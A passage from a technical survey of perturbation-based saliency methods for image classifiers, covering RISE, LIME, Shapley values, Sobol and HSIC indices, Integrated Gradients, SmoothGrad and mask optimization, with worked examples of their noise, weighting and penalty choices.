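$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big] \approx \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) derives the same interpretation of the formula, ignoring the masks' gradual edges. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

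These scores can be above zero even for pixels that have no influence on the output. Suppose the output is 1 when a mask keeps pixel A and 0 when it doesn't. A therefore scores 1. Of the masks that keep some other pixel B, half also keep A, so B scores 1/2, as does every other irrelevant pixel. This background level and the smooth masks explain why RISE maps look diffuse.

The background level also varies between images because it equals the average output over all masks. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, show one RISE map with values from 0.016 to 0.023 and another with values from 0.375 to 0.550. No fixed threshold could separate relevant from irrelevant pixels in both. They correct this by subtracting the average output over the masks that remove the pixel:

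$$S'(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid M(\lambda)=1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid M(\lambda)=0] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{M_i(\lambda) - p}{p(1-p)}\, f(x \odot M_i)$$

In the example, A now scores 1 − 0 = 1 and B scores 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. A pixel scores negative if removing it raises the output on average. The correction needs no extra queries. With enough masks, it leaves the ranking of the pixels unchanged, because it then only subtracts a constant and rescales.

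### How many masks RISE needs

For masks of zeros and ones, the standard deviation of a RISE score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[f^2 \mid M(\lambda)=1]}{p} - S(\lambda)^2\right)}$$

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many masks. In the example with pixel A, the error is $1/\sqrt N$ for A and about $0.87/\sqrt N$ for the other pixels, or roughly 0.016 and 0.014 with 4,000 masks. The RISE formula divides by $pN$, the expected number of masks that keep the pixel. Dividing by the actual number instead would eliminate the error for A and reduce the error for the other pixels to $0.71/\sqrt N$.

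An error of 0.014 is negligible when scores differ by 0.5, but real scores can be much closer together. For the map with values from 0.375 to 0.550, the formula gives an error of at most about 0.014 with 4,000 masks, less than a tenth of the range. For the map with values from 0.016 to 0.023, the error could be as high as 0.003, almost half of the range. RISE maps are therefore least reliable for images that the network rarely recognises once they are masked.

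*GeoXplain* (2026), which presents a tool for explaining weather forecasting models, reports that two independent RISE runs correlated at only about 0.06 with 32 masks, but at 0.68 with 1,024. If noise variance shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, the correlation between two runs should be $1/(1 + c/N)$ for some constant $c$. The result for 32 masks implies that $c$ is about 500, which predicts a correlation of 0.67 for 1,024 masks, very close to the reported 0.68. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.95 would take about 9,500 masks. The test covered only nine cases, so these numbers may not carry over to image classifiers.

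In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) ran a larger test on ResNet-50. They computed three independent maps for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using 32,768 masks per map, and counted the maps as stable if they differed by less than a threshold distance. Only 389 photographs had stable maps. They set the threshold partly by judgement, taking it from the peak of the distribution of distances and confirming it by eye. Even so, the result casts doubt on maps from 4,000 or 8,000 masks.

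The probability of keeping a cell also matters. For a photograph of goldfish, the maps didn't stabilise when $p$ was 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, but they did when it was 0.1. Redundant evidence may explain this. If any one of $k$ regions is enough for the class, the corrected score of each region is $(1-p)^{k-1}$. With five such regions, this is 0.06 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.66 at $p = 0.1$. At the usual setting, some of the evidence nearly always remains visible, so the masks provide little information about any one region.

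Finer grids gave more distinct peaks on individual objects. As the grid grew from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7, the maps from different runs became more alike for one photograph and less alike for another.

### LIME

LIME differs from RISE in two ways: its regions follow the content of the image, and it fits a model to the outputs instead of averaging them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any kind of classifier. For images, it works as follows:

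1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Choose at random how many superpixels to keep and which ones, turn the others grey and run the network. Repeat this many times.
3. Give each altered image $z$ a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original image $x$, $\pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, with $z_i = 1$ if superpixel $i$ is visible and 0 if it isn't, by minimising

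$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

The coefficient $w_i$ is the score of superpixel $i$. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a fixed number of superpixels with Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refit the model using only those superpixels. They used 10 superpixels in their image examples. Petsiuk and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 queries per image.

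The scores are closely related to those of RISE, despite the different procedure. If every altered image had the same weight and each superpixel were kept independently, the coefficient $w_i$ would tend to the corrected RISE score, which is the average output with superpixel $i$ visible minus the average output with it hidden.

The weights can change this result. The picture with two goldfish has four possible combinations of visible fish. With equal weights, the fitted model is $0.25 + 0.5 z_1 + 0.5 z_2$, so each fish gets 0.5. But if $\sigma$ is small, the image with both fish hidden has almost no weight. The output is 1 in the other three cases, so the best fit is a constant and both fish get 0, just as with occlusion. A small $\sigma$ therefore misses redundant evidence, but increasing it gives more weight to images that look little like the original.

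Weighting the samples lets LIME's fit concentrate on images close to the original, but it also reduces the data that the fit uses. It is therefore a weak basis for Ribeiro and colleagues' claim that LIME is fairly robust to sampling noise. If a tenth of the altered images carry nearly all the weight, 1,000 queries give about as much precision as 100. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that LIME involves several sources of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. The random choice of altered images is one. The selection step can amplify it, because a superpixel just above the cutoff in one run may be missing from the explanation in the next. Hatakeyama and colleagues note that LIME's explanations are also known to change with the division into superpixels.

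LIME can't explain some model behaviour, however many queries it makes. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so hiding superpixels can't explain the label. A linear model may also fit the outputs poorly even close to the original image, but LIME can detect this by checking how well the linear model predicts the outputs it has collected.

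### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values avoid the choice of a weighting by starting from a rule for dividing credit. Begin with every region hidden, reveal the regions one at a time in a random order, and credit each region with the change in output when it appears. The Shapley value of a region is its average credit over all possible orders. For $M$ regions, with $f(S)$ for the output when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible, this is

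$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

If a picture shows three goldfish and any one is enough for the class, the first fish added in each order gets all the credit. Each fish comes first in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. Its corrected RISE score with $p = 1/2$ is 1/4, because a fish makes a difference only when both others are hidden. The Shapley values add up to 1, the difference between the scores of the complete and the empty image, while the RISE scores add up to 3/4.

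Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue for Shapley values on the basis of three properties:

- The scores add up to the output, after allowing for the output of the empty image.
- A feature that is already missing from the input gets a score of zero.
- If the network changes so that a region contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score doesn't fall.

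Lundberg and Lee show that among all methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME with its usual weights therefore lacks either the first or the third. The result is less decisive for images because it assumes that we have already chosen what replaces a hidden region. Shapley values are unique for a grey fill and for a blurred fill, but the two sets of values can differ. Lundberg and Lee explain that using a single fill, instead of averaging over everything that the hidden regions might contain, amounts to assuming that the regions are independent and the model is linear. The regions of a photograph are not independent, and a neural network is not linear.

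The exact calculation requires the network's output for all $2^M$ possible sets of visible regions. For a 7 by 7 grid, this is about 560 trillion queries, so one map would take around 18,000 years at a thousand queries per second.

The simplest estimate uses a random sample of orders. With 49 regions, each order takes 50 queries, so 2,000 queries cover 40 orders. If revealing a region raises the output from 0 to 1 in a tenth of the orders and otherwise changes nothing, its true value is 0.1. The estimate from 40 orders has a standard error of about 0.05, or about half the true value.

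KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the scores together by a weighted linear fit like LIME's. They proved that the fit gives the Shapley values if it uses every possible mask and a mask with $k$ visible regions has the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and the complete image, which forces the scores to add up correctly. For 49 regions, the 98 masks that show or hide only one region carry almost a quarter of the remaining weight. Masks that hide about half of the regions each have a tiny weight because there are so many of them.

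In practice, KernelSHAP uses a sample of the masks. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the regression was much more accurate than averaging over orders on two decision trees, one with 10 features and one that used 3 out of 100. An image network with 49 or more interacting regions is a harder case, and the proof does not establish how many masks are enough.

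### Methods that need fewer queries

The Sobol method divides up the variance of the output. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, darken every region by a random amount instead of switching it on or off. The total Sobol index of a region is the part of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if all the other regions were fixed:

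$$T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_i(f)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} \approx \frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(f(A_j) - f(C^{(i)}_j)\big)^2$$

Here $A_j$ is a random mask, $C^{(i)}_j$ is the same mask with a new random value for region $i$, and $\hat V$ is the estimated variance of the output. The method also calculates a first-order index, which measures the effect of a region on its own. A large gap between the two indices means that the region's effect depends on other regions. In a picture of a lynx, for example, the tips of the ears mattered only when an eye was visible.

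Computing both indices for $d$ regions takes $N(d+2)$ queries. Fel and colleagues used an 11 by 11 grid and $N = 32$, for a total of 3,936 queries. They choose the masks from a sequence that covers the possible values more evenly than independent random draws. After 1,000 queries, the ranking in a Sobol map had a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking after 10,000, compared with 0.65 for RISE.

Variance has no sign, so a region can get a high score because it contains a competing object. For example, hiding a cat may raise the probability of "dog", which produces variance in that output. Fel and colleagues offer a signed version that takes its sign from occlusion and needs one more query per region. They recommend it for pictures with several labelled objects and the unsigned version for those with only one.

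The table gives the exact scores for two networks, assuming that random masks leave each region visible half the time. One network recognises the class from either of two fish, and the other needs both. Each cell lists the score of each fish, then the score of an irrelevant background region.

| Method | Either fish is enough | Both fish are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
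| RISE | 1 and 0.75 | 0.5 and 0.25 |
| Corrected RISE | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.67 and 0 | 0.67 and 0 |

The last three methods find the fish in both cases, but they produce identical maps for two networks that work differently. Occlusion distinguishes the networks, but its map for one of them is blank. A method needs information about pairs of regions to distinguish the networks without missing the fish.

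Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, provide some of this with a method based on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence. They run $N$ random masks and compare every pair of runs. A region scores highly if runs in which it was in the same state, visible or hidden, also tend to have similar outputs. In matrix form,

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_i = \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K H L H)$$

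where $K$ records whether region $i$ was in the same state in each pair of runs, $L$ records how similar the outputs were, and $H$ subtracts averages.

When each region is visible half of the time, the HSIC score is proportional to the squared distance between the distribution of outputs with the region visible and the distribution with it hidden. The corrected RISE score compares only the averages of these distributions. Suppose the output is always 0.5 when a region is hidden, and 0 or 1 with equal probability when it is visible. The averages are equal, so corrected RISE gives the region 0, while HSIC gives it a positive score. But like the Sobol index, HSIC doesn't show whether a region supports the class or counts against it.

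To measure the interaction between two regions, Novello and colleagues compute the HSIC of the regions' joint state and subtract their two individual scores. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the highest-scoring single region, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. They chose this picture as an illustration, and many others showed no significant interactions.

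HSIC reuses the same queries for every region, so unlike the Sobol method, it doesn't need more queries for a given order of error as the number of regions grows. Novello and colleagues used 764 queries for a fast version and 1,536 for a more accurate one, both on a 7 by 7 grid. RISE also reuses its queries, and its error also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, but HSIC settled on its final ranking much faster in their test. This may be partly because HSIC estimates only 49 scores on a fixed grid and spreads its masks more evenly. Settling quickly is useful but doesn't prove that the final map is right.

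### Which part of the procedure matters most

Papers on query methods usually emphasise the formula that turns outputs into scores. But LIME and RISE also differ in their regions, masks and number of queries, so comparing them doesn't isolate the formula's effect. When Petsiuk and colleagues compared the two on ResNet-50, for example, they used 8,000 queries per image for RISE and 1,000 for LIME.

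Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, separated these choices. They built more than 300 combinations of regions, masks, query numbers and formulas, and tested them with three convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which took almost a billion queries. Their measure, symmetric relevance gain, covers the image in ten steps, once starting with the lowest-scoring pixels and once with the highest-scoring ones. It is the difference between the average class outputs in the two cases, so higher is better. The table shows the results in percent for three of the formulas, averaged over the other choices:

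| Masks | Queries | LIME's fit | SHAP's fit | RISE's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one region at a time | Up to 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Show one region at a time | Up to 50 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Random | 50 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| Random | 400 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| Random | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| Few regions hidden or few shown | 400 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 15.0 |

With at least 400 random masks, the formulas differed by less than 2 points. This is expected algebraically, because RISE's average and an unweighted linear fit rank the regions in the same order when there are many random masks. With 50 masks, the linear fits did badly because 49 coefficients and a constant had to be estimated from 50 outputs, which left no extra data to average out the noise.

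The choice of masks had a much larger effect. Random masks did far better than masks that hide or show only a few regions, even though KernelSHAP's default masks resemble the second kind. This is probably because a nearly complete image still gets almost the full score and a nearly empty one gets almost none, so neither reveals much about a single region. However, the SHAP column may not represent KernelSHAP accurately, because the paper's formula multiplies the data by the weights, whereas a weighted fit would multiply them by the square roots of the weights.

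Pihlgren and Främling mainly emphasize two choices that other studies rarely examine. Using superpixels instead of a square grid raised the result for RISE's formula from 15.8 to 18.0. They also scored pixels individually, giving each one an average of the scores of nearby regions, weighted by how strongly each region's smooth mask had covered the pixel. On the square grid, this raised the result from 15.8 to 17.8, and combining it with superpixels gave 18.8. With the same regions and smoothing, the four formulas that they tested with all types of masks differed by at most 1.4 points. The regions and smoothing mattered slightly more than the formula but less than the masks and the number of queries.

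The test used older convolutional networks and covered pixels with a plain colour, much as the methods do. These choices could rank differently for a vision transformer, but a user with a fixed number of queries probably still gains more from good masks and regions than from switching formulas.

### Integrated Gradients

Some methods run the network on altered images but collect gradients instead of outputs. They need access to the network's internals, but each query provides information about every pixel.

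Like DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients can give a pixel credit even when the output has levelled off and the gradient is zero. The user chooses a baseline image $\bar x$, often black. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual image and averages the gradient along the way:

$$R_i = (x_i - \bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar x + \alpha (x - \bar x)\big)\, d\alpha$$

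In practice, the software computes the gradient at a limited number of points on the line, using one forward and one backward pass for each.

Ancona and colleagues highlight a property called completeness: the scores add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(\bar x)$, the difference between the class scores of the image and the baseline. The function $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, for which DeepLIFT's scores added up to twice the actual change, shows how this works. On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the inputs are $2\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and $h$ stays at zero until $\alpha = 1/2$. The scores are

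$$R_1 = 2\int_{1/2}^{1} \alpha\, d\alpha = \tfrac{3}{4}, \qquad R_2 = \int_{1/2}^{1} (2\alpha - 1)\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

They add up to 1, which is the change in $h$.

Completeness also lets the user check whether the software used enough points. If the software computed the gradient at only four points, $\alpha$ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the scores in this example would be 0.875 and 0.375. They add up to 1.25 instead of 1, so the user would know to add more points.

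Removing one pixel at a time is closely related to Integrated Gradients. Ancona and colleagues show that the resulting drop in the network's output equals the pixel's value times its average gradient as that pixel alone goes from zero to its actual value. Integrated Gradients changes all the pixels together, so its scores add up to the total change in output, while those of single-pixel removal generally don't. They also found that DeepLIFT often approximates Integrated Gradients well, especially for simple models, and takes much less computation.

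A complete attribution map still depends on the choice of baseline. For the linear classifier $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3$ and the image (0, 1, 1), a black baseline of (0, 0, 0) gives the scores (0, 1, −2), while a white baseline of (1, 1, 1) gives (−3, 0, 0). Both maps are complete, since the first adds up to $-1 - 0$ and the second to $-1 - 2$, but they have no nonzero pixel in common. Any pixel that matches the baseline scores zero, so with a black baseline the pixels of a black object always score zero. The map explains only how the image's score differs from the baseline's, so it is useful only if the baseline is a sensible comparison.

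### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad deals with the noise in gradient maps. The gradient of a deep network can change abruptly between images that look the same, so the method averages it over $N$ copies with random noise added:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\,(x + \eta_j), \qquad \eta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Apart from sampling error, this average is the gradient of a smoothed network, whose class score for an image is the original network's average score over noisy copies of that image. For example, the function $|x|$ has a gradient of 1 at $x = 0.1$. With noise of standard deviation 1, nearly half of the copies fall below zero, where the gradient is −1, so the average gradient is 0.08. This is the correct gradient for the smoothed function, but it doesn't show how a tiny change to $x$ would affect $|x|$ itself. Increasing $\sigma$ makes the map cleaner,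 but the smoothed network then differs more from the original.

SmoothGrad needs no baseline, but its pixel scores have no fixed sum, so they can't be checked against a known total as Integrated Gradients scores can. Like the plain gradient, it measures how sensitive the network's output is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributes to that output.

A variant called VarGrad uses the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average. It gives its highest scores to pixels whose influence is unstable, and a score of zero to a pixel that affects the class score equally in every copy. For $|x|$ at 0.1, the gradient switches between 1 and −1, so the variance is 0.99, close to its maximum. For $f(x) = x$, the gradient is always 1, so the variance is zero. This seems to conflict with Nishankar and colleagues' description of VarGrad as isolating robust structural features.

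## Finding the mask by optimization

Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 method, usually called Meaningful Perturbation, is the best-known early example of searching for a single mask by gradient descent.

### An explanation as a testable statement

Fong and Vedaldi object that most attribution maps come from heuristics and have no clear meaning. In their view, an explanation should be a rule that predicts how the network responds to a defined set of inputs. One such rule is that rotating the picture doesn't change the output. Testing it on many pictures shows how often it is wrong, which measures its faithfulness. The rule also has to be informative. A rule that covers only a rotation of zero degrees is always true but uninformative, so the useful rule covers the largest angle for which the prediction still holds.

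For attribution, mask optimization removes parts of the image instead of rotating it, and looks for the smallest region whose removal has a large effect on the network's output. The result might be that blurring a certain part of a photograph stops the network from recognising a truck. A user can check this by blurring that part and running the network once. An LRP map doesn't include such a prediction, so researchers have to find a separate way to test the map.

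However, a mask for one photograph describes the response to only one altered image, unlike the rotation rule, which covers a range of them. Fong and Vedaldi therefore designed the search so that its result should also hold for similar alterations.

### Deletion and preservation

Write $\Phi(x; m)$ for the altered image, in which the fill replaces pixels where the mask $m$ is low, and $f_c$ for the probability of class $c$. The deletion problem is

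$$m^* = \arg\min_m\; \lambda\,\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

and the preservation problem is

$$m^* = \arg\min_m\; \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values, so $\lVert 1-m\rVert_1$ is the amount removed and $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the amount kept. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit.

The deletion and preservation problems can have quite different solutions. In the picture with two goldfish, either fish alone is enough for the network to predict the class. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the mask values of the fish, a simple model of the output is $f = 1-(1-m_1)(1-m_2)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the deletion objective is 1 if the mask keeps both fish, 1.1 if it removes one and 0.2 if it removes both, so the best deletion mask removes both. The preservation objective is −0.8 if the mask keeps both fish and −0.9 if it keeps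 only one, so the best preservation mask keeps one fish, which can be either of the two.

The search uses gradient descent, which only follows small improvements, so the result can depend on the starting mask. If both fish are fully visible at the start, removing a little of one leaves the output at 1 and adds to the penalty. The deletion search therefore stays at a value of 1, although a value of 0.2 is possible. If both mask values start at 0.5, removing more of either fish lowers the output by more than it adds to the penalty, and the search goes on to remove both.

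### Masks that fool the network

These objectives often produce masks that remove very little evidence. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, assigned a probability of 0.996 to "espresso" for an image of a cup of espresso. The deletion search lowered this to 0.000 with a mask that added structured swirls along the rim of the cup. In another example, the network assigned a probability of 0.957 to "maypole". The search again reached 0.000, but it left the pole intact and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky.

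Such masks are adversarial, meaning that they add a pattern that makes the network fail. They satisfy the objective because they alter a small part of the image and sharply lower the class probability. But images altered this way would almost never occur in normal use, so the mask doesn't explain how the network recognises maypoles.

To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi extended the deletion objective:

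$$\min_m\; \lambda_1\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\sum_u \lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x_\tau; M))\big]$$

Here $m$ is a small mask, $M$ is an enlarged and blurred copy of it, and $x_\tau$ is the image shifted by a few pixels. The symbol $\nabla m(u)$ stands for the differences between a mask value and its neighbours.

The area penalty in the first term does little to prevent adversarial masks, because they are often small. The second term, called total variation, penalizes swirls and speckles because their values change from cell to cell. Enlarging a small mask rules out detail finer than its cells. The random shifts, or jitter, discourage patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, because the mask has to lower the probability on average over several positions. A blur fill can't easily create the sharp colour contrasts that a constant colour or noise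 can.

Fong and Vedaldi didn't measure the effect of each safeguard separately, but their two failed searches used different settings. The espresso search used penalties ten times weaker than usual and applied all three fills together. The maypole search used the usual penalties with a constant fill and still produced an adversarial mask. The penalties alone are therefore not enough, and the fill probably matters a great deal. Recent work still uses blur for this reason. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), for example, looks for pixels that preserve a vision encoder's internal representation, and keeps blurred content in the image to reduce artifacts.

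### One run of the search

With the standard settings for GoogLeNet, a run has five steps:

1. Blur a circle in the centre of the image and enlarge it until the class probability has fallen by 99 percent of the drop that blurring the whole image would cause. Soften the edge of this circle and shrink it to a mask of 28 by 28 values.
2. Enlarge the mask eightfold to 224 by 224 pixels and blur it with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
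3. Shift the image by 0 to 3 pixels, blur it where the mask is low, and run the network.
4. Use a backward pass to find how each of the 784 mask values affects the objective. Update them with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 300 updates.

Fong and Vedaldi report in *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"* that the circle worked better as a starting mask than random values or a mask filled entirely with 0, 0.5 or 1. The goldfish example suggests that a fully visible image is a bad start because the first small removals have no effect where evidence is redundant.

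The standard weights are $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$, $\lambda_2 = 10^{-2}$ and $\beta = 3$. With these weights, removing all 784 cells adds only 0.078 to the objective, while the class probability can fall by almost 1. The total variation penalty is much stronger. A jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring cells adds 0.01, as much as removing 100 cells. Removing a 10 by 10 block with hard edges therefore adds 0.01 for its area and 0.40 for the 40 jumps around it.

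The exponent makes the penalty much smaller for gradual edges than for sharp ones. Four steps of 0.25 add up to $4 \times 0.25^3 = 0.0625$ times the penalty for one full jump. The best mask therefore usually has soft edges and many intermediate values, so someone who wants a definite region has to choose a threshold.

The masks also missed very small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi blamed on the area and total variation penalties. In pictures of a vestment and a passenger car, the mask covered only a small part of the object. For a picture of a holster that was hard even for a person to make out, the search failed to converge for several networks.

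They also compared the two objectives by eye and preferred the deletion masks. A picture usually contains some evidence that a deletion search can remove, but if the network barely recognises the object, a preservation search may have to create artifacts to raise the class probability.

### What the masks revealed

The method's most convincing results are those that Fong and Vedaldi could check by hand. In a photograph that GoogLeNet classified as "chocolate sauce" with probability 0.610, the mask marked a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Blurring a box around the jar lowered the probability to 0.351, and blurring one around the spoon lowered it to 0.015. The network had apparently learned to associate spoons with the label. Fong and Vedaldi looked at some "chocolate sauce" images in ImageNet and found that more seemed to contain spoons than jars.

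A similar check used an image of a pickup truck in which contrastive Excitation Backprop had highlighted the rear bumper. Blurring the bumper raised the probability of "pickup" from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper had counted slightly against the class. Blurring the area marked by the mask lowered the probability to 0.018.

Fong and Vedaldi also used the masks to test a general hypothesis, that faces matter more than feet for recognising animals. They compared mask values around the eyes and feet in 3,558 images from 76 classes. The average value was lower at the eyes in every class, which in a deletion mask means that the eyes mattered more. On average, the value at the feet was 3.82 times the value at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison.

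Another experiment tested whether the masks were adversarial. On 5,000 images, Fong and Vedaldi smoothed the masks, turned them into regions with hard edges, and replaced those regions with blur, a constant colour or noise. The class probability fell quickly in all three cases, although the search had used only blur. An adversarial pattern would probably not have survived both the simplification and the change of fill, so there is good reason to think that most masks marked real evidence for the class.

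They also compared the masks with six other kinds of map by finding, for each map, the smallest box that removed between 80 and 99 percent of the class probability when blurred. The masks gave the smallest boxes on average. This result is weaker because the search had optimised its masks for blurring on the same network.

In a further test, they added adversarial noise to images so that the network misclassified them, and then blurred the region that the mask marked for the wrong class. The original prediction ranked first again in 40.64 percent of 5,000 images. They didn't report results for blurring a random region of the same size, which might also remove some of the noise.

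### Results on localization

To test localization, Fong and Vedaldi turned each map into a box around the object and compared it with a hand-drawn box on about 50,000 ImageNet images. A result counted as an error if the overlap was less than half of the total area the two boxes covered. They used three kinds of threshold to choose which part of the map to box: a fixed value, a share of the map's total, and a multiple of its average. The table gives the error in percent.

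| Method | Fixed value | Share of total | Multiple of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 46.0 | 43.9 | 41.7 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 50.2 | 47.0 | 42.0 |
| Excitation Backprop | 46.1 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| Occlusion | 51.2 | 49.4 | 48.6 |
| Mask, settings for localization | 44.0 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
| Mask, standard settings | 48.4 | 46.1 | 46.0 |

The better mask results come from a search that lowered the probabilities of the five most likely classes together, so that the mask would cover more of the object. It also used $\lambda_1 = 10^{-3}$ and $\beta = 2$ for sharper masks. With the standard settings, the error was 3 to 4 points higher, and Grad-CAM did slightly better when the box used a fixed value.

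Like Chang and colleagues with FIDO, Fong and Vedaldi hadn't expected small masks to score very well against boxes drawn around whole objects. The spoon in the chocolate sauce picture would count as an error in this comparison, although it was the method's most useful finding. The difference between the two settings is more worrying, because it shows how much the map depends on weights that someone has to choose. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) lists the choice of these weights and artifacts as the method's two main drawbacks.

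### Why the penalties cannot be compared

Fong and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the objective adds the network's response, the mask's area and the mask's smoothness, which have no common unit. Weighting these terms differently gives different masks, and there is no clear way to choose between them.

For example, suppose that the best masks of three sizes give the following class scores, and that the preservation search subtracts $\lambda$ for every percent of the image that it keeps:

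| Area kept | Class score | Objective at $\lambda = 0.1$ | Objective at $\lambda = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 15% | 6.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 20% | 8 | 6 | 2 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$ the search selects the 20 percent mask, and at $\lambda = 0.3$ it selects the 10 percent mask. It does not select the 15 percent mask at any value of $\lambda$. The choice also depends on the scale of the class scores. Doubling all the weights and biases in the network's last layer would double these scores without changing which class scores highest, but at $\lambda = 0.3$ the search would switch from the 10 percent mask to the 20 percent mask.

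Fong and colleagues therefore fix the area and maximise only the class score:

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \lVert m\rVert_1 = a|\Omega|} S_c(m \otimes x)$$

Here $a$ is the share of the image to keep, $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels, $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of smooth masks, and $m \otimes x$ is the image with everything outside the mask blurred. They solve this problem for several areas and pick the smallest one that reaches a target score $S_0$:

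$$a^* = \min\{a : S_c(m_a \otimes x) \ge S_0\}$$

The mask $m_{a^*}$ is called an extremal perturbation. The target is normally the class score of the original image. In the example, a target of 6 gives an area of 10 percent and a target of 8 gives 20 percent. Doubling all the scores would also double the target and leave the masks unchanged.

The search uses masks covering 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the image. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping only the best 15 percent or so gave a higher score than the whole picture. Blurring only the best 20 percent lowered the score about as far as blurring everything. The search had chosen the blurred regions for preservation, so in this picture the same region was both sufficient and necessary for the class.

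The method also has a deletion version, which minimises the score of what remains outside the mask, and a hybrid version, which maximises the score inside the mask minus the score outside.

### Keeping the mask at a fixed area

Gradient descent needs mask values that can change gradually, but the final mask should contain only zeros and ones. One could count the values close to 1 and penalise the wrong number, but then someone has to define "close". Fong and colleagues avoid this by sorting the mask values from lowest to highest and comparing them with a list $r_a$ that has the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones:

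$$R_a(m) = \lVert \mathrm{sort}(m) - r_a\rVert^2$$

Suppose a mask has four values, (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0), and the target area is half of the image. The sorted values are (0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9) and the target list is (0, 0, 1, 1). The loss is $0 + 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.18$. Reducing the loss raises 0.6 and 0.9 and lowers 0.1, so the mask approaches (1, 0, 1, 0).

The loss depends on the individual mask values as well as the total area. Four values of 0.5 also add up to half of the image, but their loss is 1, because each is 0.5 away from its target. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) explain in *Supplementary Materials for "Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks"* that the backward pass handles sorting by returning each derivative to the position its value came from.

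The search maximises $S_c(m \otimes x) - \lambda R_a(m)$, which again includes a weight. Here $\lambda$ enforces the area rather than trading it off against the score, so once it is large enough to do that, increasing it further should have little effect on the mask. Fong and colleagues start $\lambda$ at 300 and double it twice during the search.

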